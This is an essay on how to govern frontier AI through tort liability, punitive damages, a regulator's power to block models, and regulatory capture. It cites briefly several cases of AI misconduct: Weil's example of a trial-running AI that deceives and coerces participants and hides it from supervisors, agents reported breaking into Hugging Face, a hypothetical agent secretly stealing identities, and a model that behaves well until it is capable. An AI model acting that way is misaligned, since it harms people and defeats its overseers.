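Families have brought many of the early cases against AI companies. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Ramakrishnan, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch the model a day before a rival's. They also accuse Altman of personally overruling staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replied that the model had passed thorough testing, including for its effects on users' mental health.

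In December 2025, another suit alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him before he killed her. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued, alleging that ChatGPT had planned how she should reduce the medicine keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The same month, Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

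State officials have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. California sued over the Hugging Face break-in a month later. A state can afford a long lawsuit that few families could, but an attorney general is a politician who decides which companies to pursue. Private suits matter partly because they don't depend on that decision.

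The courts have resolved little so far. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a mother's suit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's death. The company and Google settled that case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury decided them. Most of the private suits concern harm to individual users of a company's own products. They will help to establish what care a developer owes and how plaintiffs can prove carelessness, but a lawsuit over a catastrophe would involve far more victims, and the damages would far exceed what any company could pay.

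### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that AI companies take too many risks because other people bear most of the potential harm. Weil wants to adapt tort law so that companies expect to pay for all the harm they might cause. A company would then take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm they prevented, without an official having to tell it which ones to take.

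Weil's plan begins with strict liability. He thinks the court in a negligence trial would consider only whether a company had used well-established safety methods, and those may not be enough when nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe. *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) compares this with a trial over a car accident. The court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a lighter car would have been adequate. Strict liability would give the driver a reason to consider both questions before setting out.

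Developers would also have to carry insurance, and the required amount would rise as models become more dangerous. A reckless chief executive may ignore a small chance of disaster, but an insurer that would have to pay for it has a reason to be careful. A developer could not release its model unless it bought a policy or raised enough money to cover the risk on its own.

Weil's last proposal deals with disasters too large for anyone to pay for. *Compensatory damages* cover a victim's actual loss, while *punitive damages* are an extra sum that courts usually reserve for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would have courts also award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that the company had risked a much larger one. The company would then pay for the catastrophe it had risked before one happened, when a court could still order the payment.

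He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that releasing such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

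Weil admits that current law is an obstacle. Courts would have to award punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness, and they have been reluctant to let these damages be many times larger than the compensation. In his example, they are 200 times larger. He thinks state courts have the power to make these changes, but that legislation would be quicker and would give companies advance notice.

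### The limit that bankruptcy sets

The clinical trial example also doesn't adjust for the chance that the smaller accident never happens. Weil's follow-up, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, explains that his formula is meant to make companies expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. But a company pays punitive damages only if the smaller accident happens. If that accident had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, the award would have to be ten times larger, or $20 billion, to have the same effect on the company's decision.

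This makes a great difference for the worst risks. Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, a figure mentioned in AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The expected harm is:

8 billion × $10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $80 billion

Nobody could sue after human extinction, so the company must pay when a related but smaller harm occurs, such as an agent escaping and damaging an electricity company's computers. If that has a 1% chance of happening, the necessary award is:

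$80 billion ÷ 0.01 = $8 trillion

No company could pay this, since it is more than four times what Anthropic was worth at the end of its first day on the stock market. A company worth $1.75 trillion can lose no more than that, so a 1% chance of losing it all is an expected loss of $17.5 billion. The company would therefore take account of less than a quarter of the harm it was risking.

Beyond that point, extra danger does not increase the company's expected loss. If a hasty launch doubled the risk of extinction to two in a million, the expected harm would rise to $160 billion and the proper award to $16 trillion. But the company's expected loss would still be $17.5 billion, because bankruptcy limits what it can pay.

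Insurance raises the limit only slightly. Weil told AXRP that the largest policies now cover around $10 billion. That would pay for about a thousand deaths at $10 million each, or roughly 0.125% of the $8 trillion award. A proposal in Lawfare would have frontier companies share residual liability, which could raise the limit further because rivals would help pay when one company cannot. Even then, five companies each worth $1.75 trillion would have to sell almost everything they own to cover the award.

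Insurance is more useful for changing what a company does before an accident. An insurer facing a 1% chance of paying out $10 billion would have to charge at least $100 million, but might charge less if the developer reduced the risk by isolating its agents better. The developer would have a reason to improve its safeguards this year, even if its managers thought an accident unlikely.

Legislators would still have to decide how much insurance to require. Requiring cover for the full $8 trillion would in effect ban the model, while requiring only $10 billion would leave most of the risk uncovered. Weil suggests that a regulator could set the amount for each model, which he prefers to simply allowing or forbidding it. But an official who could set the amount anywhere from $10 billion to $8 trillion would have almost as much power as one who could refuse a licence.

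The plan works much better when smaller accidents are likely. If the related harm in the example had a 50% chance of occurring, the award would be $160 billion, which the largest developers could pay. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that his method fails for catastrophes that aren't preceded by smaller accidents, such as one caused by a model that behaved well until it was capable enough to do enormous damage. Companies might also find cheap ways to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil would therefore impose the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

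### Would negligence work better?

Ramakrishnan thinks the bankruptcy problem is a reason to keep negligence as the main rule. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it has a financial reason to choose the more dangerous release. Under negligence, a company that made the safer choice might persuade a jury that it had been careful, and would then owe nothing.

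This is a good argument about companies already close to ruin, provided they trust juries to recognise careful behaviour. It does not address the danger that remains after a company has taken every reasonable precaution. If that danger caused harm, the company would owe nothing and the victims would bear the whole loss.

Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would deprive people of useful technology. A model that teaches programming will sometimes teach a future thief, and one that gives accurate information about medicine doses may help someone harm themselves. If the developer must pay for every such harm, it may make the model refuse far too many harmless questions, even though most of the people asking would benefit. Weil answers that governments should reward those benefits with grants or tax credits. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general grant would not change the company's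 calculation about a particular question, because the company would still save money by refusing to answer it.

They also disagree about how narrowly courts will look at carelessness. Ramakrishnan argues that a company could not escape liability by saying that no known precaution would have worked, because releasing the model may itself be careless. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges may treat AI models the same way, but nobody can be sure until they have decided more cases.

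A narrower reform might satisfy both sides in many cases. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. The user's family would then not need further proof of what the company did wrong. Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill for a similar problem. Under the bill, a developer would be liable if, for example, a user asked an AI agent to start a profitable business and it secretly began stealing people's identities, as long as neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it.

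### Acting after the harm

van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should mainly fill gaps until a proper regulatory system exists, and support that system afterwards. A regulator can order a company to fix a weakness before anyone is hurt. A court normally waits for an injury, and the case may then take years. Nor does tort law deal well with harms that are spread very widely, such as damage to an election.

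Supporters of liability reply that companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit long before anyone sues. A court can also judge a decision with better information than a regulator had in advance. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes this point about AI, since nobody yet knows which precautions work best. This is a good reason not to write every precaution into law, but it holds only if the company and the courts are still able to learn from the first serious accident.

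The threat of lawsuits can make a company less safe. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer may avoid investigating dangers, because a record of what it knew could help a plaintiff win punitive damages. A company that has already caused a ruinous accident may also gamble on a risky new model before the case ends, hoping to earn enough to survive. Legislators could reduce the first problem by penalising companies that fail to look for harm or disclose it, and by making directors personally liable for certain catastrophes if the company had not hired independent evaluators.

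Ramakrishnan has become less confident in liability as AI has advanced. In his 2024 newspaper article *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*, he suggested that it might be too early for detailed regulation because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought these abilities were appearing, and that independent bodies needed legal authority to check developers' work before anyone was harmed. This is the better view for catastrophic risk because, as calculated above, a court could make a company pay for only a small part of the danger.

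### Proving the cause

Even a careless company may escape liability if the victim cannot show what caused the harm. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of how people use it, but it has no such records when an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. Liability can therefore favour open-weight releases, even though they are riskier, because victims will find it harder to trace harm back to them.

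A plaintiff suing for negligence must also show that more care would have prevented the injury. If a company skipped a week of testing, for example, the plaintiff must show that the week would have revealed the fault. Weil thinks this will often be impossible to prove, because even developers do not fully understand how their models work. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have relaxed the burden of proof in similar cases. When a manufacturer fails to warn customers about a danger, many courts presume that the customers would have followed a warning. This helps only people who can trace the attack to a particular company.

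### Judges, jurors and experts

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that it is too early to rely heavily on tort law, because social norms about AI are still forming and judges without deep technical knowledge could shape the technology in unintended ways. He also thinks that judges and state legislators lack the tools to apply the law consistently and fairly. Lyons argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025) that special penalties for AI would favour rich organisations over start-ups and non-profits. If so, a rule meant to restrain the largest developers could leave them with fewer competitors.

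Weil replies that uncertainty is a better argument against detailed regulation than against liability, since officials would have to decide even earlier and with less evidence. This is convincing for ordinary negligence cases, because juries regularly decide difficult medical and engineering disputes after hearing experts from both sides. It is less convincing for the punitive damages he proposes. A jury would have to choose between one expert who put the risk of extinction at one in a million and another who put it at one in a thousand, and the second figure would make the award a thousand times larger.

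Weil told AXRP that juries need only be right on average, because what matters is how much companies expect to pay. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If one jury sets the award ten times too low and another sets it ten times too high, the low award saves the company money, but the company may go bankrupt before paying most of the excess in the high one. Companies would then expect to pay too little, even if the juries were right on average.

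Good experts may also be hard to find, because many have the same ties to the companies as auditors do. But in court, the opposing lawyer can question an expert about these ties in front of the jury.

### What lawyers gain

Giving courts more power over AI also gives more influence to the lawyers who bring the cases. American plaintiffs' lawyers commonly work for a share of what their client wins, often around a third. People who could never pay by the hour can therefore sue, but this arrangement also leads lawyers to prefer cases with large awards, and they may ignore people with smaller losses. In Weil's clinical trial, a one-third fee would come to about $670 million. Ball points out that some people who want more software liability are trial lawyers with a business to promote.

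Weil has proposed paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund, according to the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That could reduce the windfall for lawyers, though someone would have to control the fund. In any case, a law firm has much less power than a licensing board, because it has to convince a judge and jury whom it did not choose alone.

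### Immunity

Congress could undo much of this decentralised system with one statute capping AI companies' liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what nuclear power companies could owe after an accident and required them to buy insurance up to the cap. Weil opposes a similar law for AI because the public would bear the largest losses, which are the ones he most wants companies to worry about.

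The case for immunity is stronger when lawsuits threaten something people need. Lawsuits drove some vaccine makers out of the American market, and research revived after Congress protected the remaining ones from most suits. But Congress also created a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. An AI law that removed the right to sue without giving victims another way to get compensation would shift the loss from the company to them.

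Several current proposals would limit liability. The White House's March 2026 framework would protect developers, and Ball would give immunity from some claims in return for private certification. The FRONTIER Act would leave general laws in place, so ordinary negligence claims would probably survive. A company seeking immunity has to persuade one legislature instead of hundreds of juries, so immunity is an obvious target for lobbying.

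Governments are already immune from many lawsuits. Someone injured by a company's AI agent may be able to sue the company before a jury, but might have no case if a government agency had been running the same agent. Weil accepts that liability is a weak way to restrain officials, who worry more about politics than about damages that taxpayers would pay.

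## Whether the regulator becomes a new centre of power

Lawsuits give officials little reason to be careful, so a law that creates an AI regulator has to limit the regulator's power in some other way. Jeremy Howard feared a licensing board that would be dangerously powerful from the start. Dean Ball's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that even a modest, well-meaning regulator would gradually start to control how people use AI in ordinary life.

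### How a small agency grows

Ball's example is the Frontier Model Division, a state agency that California's SB 1047 would have created. It would mainly have collected safety certificates from the developers of the most expensive models, and would have had no power to approve or reject a model. Ball thinks the same thing would happen to any agency that regulates AI models instead of what people do with them.

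He asks what the Division's staff would do. If terrorists were using AI to attack water plants, the FBI and the state's Attorney General would take charge. Without such attacks, the staff would have little to do except file certificates, and they would want to justify their budget.

Ball then imagines many parents teaching their children at home with AI, or moving them to private schools that use AI to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils and lay off staff. California's teachers' unions are powerful, and legislators soon ask whether AI tutors are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens if a child asks how to make a bomb.

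The Division has no authority over education, but it holds safety certificates for the models that do the tutoring. Its officials could reread a certificate, decide that the developer's assurances are inadequate, and demand the company's records or press for a lawsuit. Grateful legislators might then give the Division more staff and a wider remit. This scenario is more believable than one about a would-be tyrant because nobody in it takes a bribe or breaks the law.

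### How well the argument holds up

An AI safety agency would have had work to do in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The FBI mostly investigates crimes, so another body would still have to look for dangers beforehand. A busy agency may also want a bigger budget, but its staff would be more likely to ask for powers over escaped agents than over the use of AI for homework. An agency that could only file documents might have had too little to do even that year, which is a reason to give a regulator more than paperwork.

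Ball is right that general-purpose models affect almost every trade. He relies on the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. If so, the best tutor will often be the same model that could help someone attack a power station. An official who can restrict that model because of the attack risk can also restrict it because of how it tutors.

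The pressure from threatened professions is plausible too. Teachers, doctors and lawyers can already ask legislators or professional boards for rules about AI in their own field, so they don't need a frontier AI agency to defend their jobs. But an agency would offer them a quieter route, since it can act without a public vote. How far it could go would depend on the wording of the law. SB 1047 would have required developers to provide "reasonable" assurance that their models were safe, and a determined official can nearly always find an assurance unreasonable. A law that required companies to run a particular test would be harder to misuse.

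The Division could also have widened its own remit. SB 1047 covered a new model only if it cost at least $100 million to train. For *fine-tuned* models, which are existing models adapted with further training, coverage depended only on whether the adaptation used enough computing power to meet a threshold. The Division could change that threshold at will, and Ball saw nothing to stop it from setting one threshold for education and another for legal services.

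This was a flaw, and legislators removed the Division from the bill in August 2024, before Governor Newsom vetoed it. But removing it made the rules harder to update. LawAI points out that the final draft contained almost no way to do so. More efficient training may make smaller models dangerous, while some models that the law covers may turn out to be harmless. An agency would need the power to change the threshold to correct either problem.

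Careful drafting cannot stop a legislature from expanding an agency later. However, voters can see a new statute and vote against the legislators who passed it, so this kind of expansion is easier to contest than a change that officials make to a threshold themselves. Ball expected the process to take ten or twenty years. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so its history is little evidence either way.

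### Waiting for a panic

A reader who shared Ball's concerns replied below the essay that having no agency might be worse, because if a scandal broke out, politicians would create a regulator during a moral panic, with broader powers and the same bad incentives. The reader preferred a minimal law passed calmly before any scandal.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took about six weeks to pass the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. Many of those powers went to existing agencies, such as the FBI. A modest AI regulator might likewise reduce the demand for a new agency after a disaster, but it might also give politicians a convenient place to put new powers.

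The events of June 2026 are better evidence for the reader's view, because the government blocked a model without any AI regulator. The executive order of 2 June stated that its voluntary testing scheme did not authorise mandatory licensing. Within two weeks the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, and demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable. Anthropic did not, so they imposed the controls. Ball could not establish how serious the jailbreak was or exactly what officials had asked for, because the government published so little.

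Ball contrasts this with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A statute lists the reasons for which the FDA may reject a drug. The agency must explain its objections in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Ball does not want an "FDA for AI", but he now calls for Congress to pass a law that restrains both the industry and the government. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also concluded that the episode strengthened the case for a statute.

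Ball and Cato both argued that the government still had power without a statute, and that officials were free to improvise in using it. Neither was endorsing a powerful regulator. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the improvisation an "unprecedented" use of export control law.

### Anthropic's framework

*Blocking power* is legal authority to stop, delay or reverse the release of a model. Ball's objection matters most here, because officials who can halt a company's main product can do far more damage than officials who collect certificates. Amodei nonetheless defended blocking power in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, comparing frontier models to aeroplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground if they are unsafe. He also wrote that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or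 companies.

The comparison with aviation is useful, but it makes regulating AI look easier than it is. Engineers agree far more on how to test a wing than on how to test an AI system for loss of control. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely more on judgement than an aviation regulator does, which leaves more room for mistakes and favouritism.

In its Advanced AI Framework, published the same month, Anthropic (2026) tried to limit that room. The framework concerns only four risks, namely biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would let an agency act only if:

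- the developer had failed to complete or publish a required report or evaluation;
- the outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

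Anthropic offers several protections against abuse by the regulator and invites legislators to combine them. The agency might have to sue for every remedy. In an emergency, it might be able to impose a temporary remedy, which would lapse unless a court upheld it. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could challenge its decisions through a fast court process. Under an option called "cabined discretion", the agency also could not act on its own opinion of the risk.

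These limits would have blocked the most direct route in Ball's story, because officials worried about school jobs could not reread a safety report and declare it inadequate. They might still object that the evaluator was not "sufficiently" qualified, a term almost as open to interpretation as SB 1047's "reasonable" assurance. Published qualification standards for evaluators would remove much of that discretion.

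### The leaked draft bill

Anthropic later turned some of these ideas into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk also had to meet California's threshold of more than $1 billion of damage or 50 casualties, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

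The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue an order. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He is right that this omission would tilt the decision towards release.

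The draft would also weaken the evidence that reaches the court. Anthropic's framework had suggested exploring licences for evaluators and assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Calvin thought the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because state legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risk.

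Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the role of the courts in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He wanted judges to act quickly, as they can over urgent workplace dangers. But he accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and promised to revise the wording on state law.

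Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, thinks officials should take the model down first and argue about it afterwards, since some AI disasters could not be undone. He notes that this already happened to Fable 5, though through an improvised process. A formal power that the company could quickly challenge in court would be an improvement.

Anthropic has good reason to fear officials who can act first, given how the Pentagon treated it, but its draft bill would not have protected it very well. Cimino said the bill would leave in place national security powers, including the export controls that officials used against Fable. Those controls have looser limits, so a Commerce Secretary with weak evidence might avoid the court and use them again. A bill that limits the power to block models should therefore also say when officials may use export controls against a model's ordinary users.

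### The European Commission

The European Union has already given a regulator strong powers over frontier models. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), national authorities enforce much of the EU's AI Act, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, ask companies to restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine companies that refuse. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that enforcement begins in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

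Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's recent revenue, that would be about $2 billion a year, far more than California can seek for a violation of SB 53.

The European Commission adopted a separate regulation that sets out how it must use these powers, including how it chooses independent experts to help evaluate a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a company can see the file and reply in writing to the preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and the regulation also sets time limits for bringing a case and protects confidential information. A draft from March would have allowed interim measures in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office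 Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), written for the technology industry, asked for stronger rights of defence.

Ball's fear of an expanding regulator applies to the Commission in a different form, because the Commission investigates companies, decides whether they broke the rules and sets the fines. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine only after the Commission has imposed it. But the Commission has 27 members from 27 countries, so a politician with a grudge would find it harder to direct than a department under a single Secretary.

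The EU regulator's first major test has moved slowly. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered these incidents. Some argued that a research exemption put internal testing beyond the Commission's reach. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, though formal investigations could open that month. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened more than four months earlier.

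### What the safeguards cost in time

Most limits on blocking power also slow it down, though some cost far more time than others.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Stops officials from using a law about catastrophes against AI tutors | A danger missing from the list may need a new law |
| Written standards | Make it harder to treat two similar models differently | Take months to write and can go out of date |
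| Written reasons | Give the company and the public something to challenge | Take days to prepare, and some details could help attackers |
| Review by a court | Puts the decision before someone outside the agency | Can take weeks if the judge must rule first, but costs little time if the judge rules afterwards |
| Expiry date | Ends an order that officials can no longer justify | Makes the agency prove its case again while the danger continues |
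| Several members | Stops one official from acting alone | Delays action until enough members agree |

The timing of the court's review matters most. Anthropic waited 17 days for a temporary order against the Pentagon and more than five months for a judgment. If an agency had to wait 17 days for permission to stop a model, people could misuse the model in the meantime. If the agency could act before the review, the company would lose 17 days of sales, which is expensive but usually reversible.

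Giving the regulator a narrow purpose is a drawback only when a danger is missing from its list of risks, but then it is a serious one. For example, OpenAI's governance framework tracks harmful manipulation, which is not one of Anthropic's four risks. An agency confined to those four could not block a model for being dangerously good at manipulating people.

A board with several members protects companies less in the United States than in Europe, because the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. The members could still insist on recording their votes and reasons, so a president who wanted to punish a company would have to do it more openly.

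### Stopping the model that can attack a grid

Consider again the model, three weeks from release, that can guide a patient attacker past its filter and into a regional electricity grid.

Under Anthropic's framework, the agency's power to act would depend largely on the outside evaluator. If the evaluator found a significant risk despite the filter, the agency could go to court. If the evaluator thought the filter was good enough, an agency with "cabined discretion" could not act, even if its own engineers had easily bypassed the filter. The framework also covers the risk from models "as deployed" and requires risk reports only every six months. Unless legislators required an evaluation before each major release, the agency might have no grounds to act until the model was already on sale.

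The draft bill would make the agency's task harder. A regional blackout could easily cause more than $1 billion of damage, and cyberattacks are on the bill's list. But the company's lawyers could argue that no attack was imminent, because nobody was known to be planning one and the model was not yet available. The judge would then weigh the company's lost sales and its users' inconvenience, with no instruction to weigh the risk of a blackout. The agency might well lose, or win only after the model has launched.

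The European Commission could demand access to the model and bring in experts. It might persuade the company to postpone the European launch, since a fine of $2 billion would probably cost more than a few weeks' delay. But attackers outside Europe could still use the model against a European grid while it was off the European market.

On paper, all three designs would apply the same rules to the company and its rival. This matters because the rival plans to launch a similar model a month later. If officials blocked the company's model and approved the rival's, the company would need to see the reasons for both decisions to show that officials had favoured its rival.

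### Too weak to abuse, too weak to help

A regulator too weak to abuse its power may also be too weak to stop a dangerous release. Suppose developers propose 50 releases a year, two of them dangerous. An agency that can act on reasonable suspicion stops both but also delays five safe releases. A court that demands proof of imminent danger delays no safe releases but stops only one of the dangerous ones.

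If each delay costs $1 billion, the looser rule is worthwhile when the extra release it stops would have caused more than $5 billion of expected damage. A 5% chance of a $100 billion disaster amounts to exactly $5 billion. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well, so people who agree on all the other facts may still disagree about the rule.

This calculation also assumes that officials make only honest mistakes. If they used the looser rule to punish one company for criticising the president, they would do much more harm than a delay would. Other companies would learn to keep quiet, and the public would lose some of the people best placed to warn it about AI and the government. This risk justifies a rule that slows officials down somewhat, but not one so strict that they could never use it.

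A short emergency order would make the choice less severe. Congress could let an agency halt a model for ten days if it published its reasons and identified one of a few listed dangers. The order would lapse unless a judge extended it, and the judge would have to consider both the harm from releasing the model and the harm from blocking it. The electricity company should also be able to ask for an order, so that the agency would have to explain itself if it ignored the danger.

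For the grid model, ten days might be enough for independent testers to show whether the filter worked, though probably not for the company to build a better one. Officials could still abuse the power by issuing one order after another, so the law would have to forbid a second order based on the same evidence. Private threats to issue an order would be harder to prevent, because a judge would have no written decision to review.

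## Capture: when companies shape the rules that bind them

Strict limits on an AI regulator's powers protect companies from the regulator but do not stop companies from influencing it. *Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Opponents of AI regulation often predict it, and so do some people who want strict rules.

### What counts as capture

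George Stigler, the economist who had criticised Galbraith, made the idea famous in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). A state can ban or require things and give or take money, so every industry has a reason to seek its help. Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but later writers attached it to his theory.

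A law can benefit a company and still serve the public, as a seat belt requirement benefits seat belt makers and saves lives. George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" argues that industries generally acquire regulation and that it mainly serves them, which would make Anthropic's request for an AI law a reason to suspect the law. But a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

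The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a harder test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They count regulation as captured only if it moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". According to the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they complain that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to prove what caused it.

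The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the aims of laws Congress has passed as a substitute, so that capture means steering policy away from those aims. This definition covers an agency that neglects its duties but not companies' influence on the statute itself, and so far most disputes over AI regulation have been about what the statutes should say.

New York's RAISE Act shows why capture is hard to prove. OpenAI praised the result when amendments aligned the act with California's law, but Governor Hochul had her own reason for wanting them, since she thought the original duties were too vague. A critic would have to show that lobbying caused the amendments and that they left the public worse off.

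### Compliance costs and smaller rivals

Companies could benefit from regulation that hurts their competitors more. Suppose a new law requires every frontier developer to spend $5 million a year on tests, reports and lawyers. One company earns $1 billion a year and another earns $10 million:

$5 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.5% of revenue

$5 million ÷ $10 million = 50% of revenue

The cost would barely affect the larger company, while the smaller one might have to close or sell itself to a rival. The larger company could therefore profit from a law that raises its own costs. The law might still be worth having, because rules can improve health or safety and still reduce competition, as the economist Sam Peltzman points out, according to Conversable Economist (2022). Large drug companies can more easily afford the trials that the FDA requires than small ones can, and the American banking reforms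 of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of the market.

SB 53 avoids most of this problem by applying its most expensive duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The company earning $10 million would not have to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. If it had trained a model above the computing threshold, it would still have to report critical safety incidents, but that should cost far less than $5 million.

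The threshold gives less help to a challenger that is close to it. Suppose a company with $490 million in revenue could win another $20 million of business at a 10% profit margin. It would gain $2 million but take on a $5 million compliance bill, leaving it $3 million worse off. That bill would be about 1% of its revenue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so the same bill would be less than 0.02% of its full-year revenue.

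A fast-growing company would probably accept the loss, because it would expect to be far above the threshold within a year or two. Legislators could also phase in the duties, for example by requiring a framework at $500 million and an audit only at $2 billion.

However, a revenue threshold reduces safety, because revenue is a good guide to whether a company can afford to comply but not to how dangerous its model is. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and billions from investors could train a model as dangerous as Anthropic's without having to publish a framework.

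Delay, like expense, can burden some companies more than others. If a licence took six months to obtain, Anthropic could keep selling its older models while it waited. A challenger with no other product and enough cash for a year would spend half of that cash waiting.

Established companies can also seek technical standards that suit their own methods. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that the first companies in a market are the first to gain political influence, and can use it against newcomers with a better approach. Newcomers may then copy the established approach to avoid political opposition, and nobody explores the alternatives. For example, a rule that developers must monitor every use of a model would suit companies that run models on their own servers, but a developer that publishes open weights could not comply. Exempting small companies would only postpone this problem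 until they grew.

### Dependence on company expertise

Capture need not involve corruption, as Ball points out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise their ignorance ask for help, and the people best able to give it often work for the companies the rules will bind.

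In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that pursued some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. These are informed opinions from before SB 53, and they do not show that capture had occurred.

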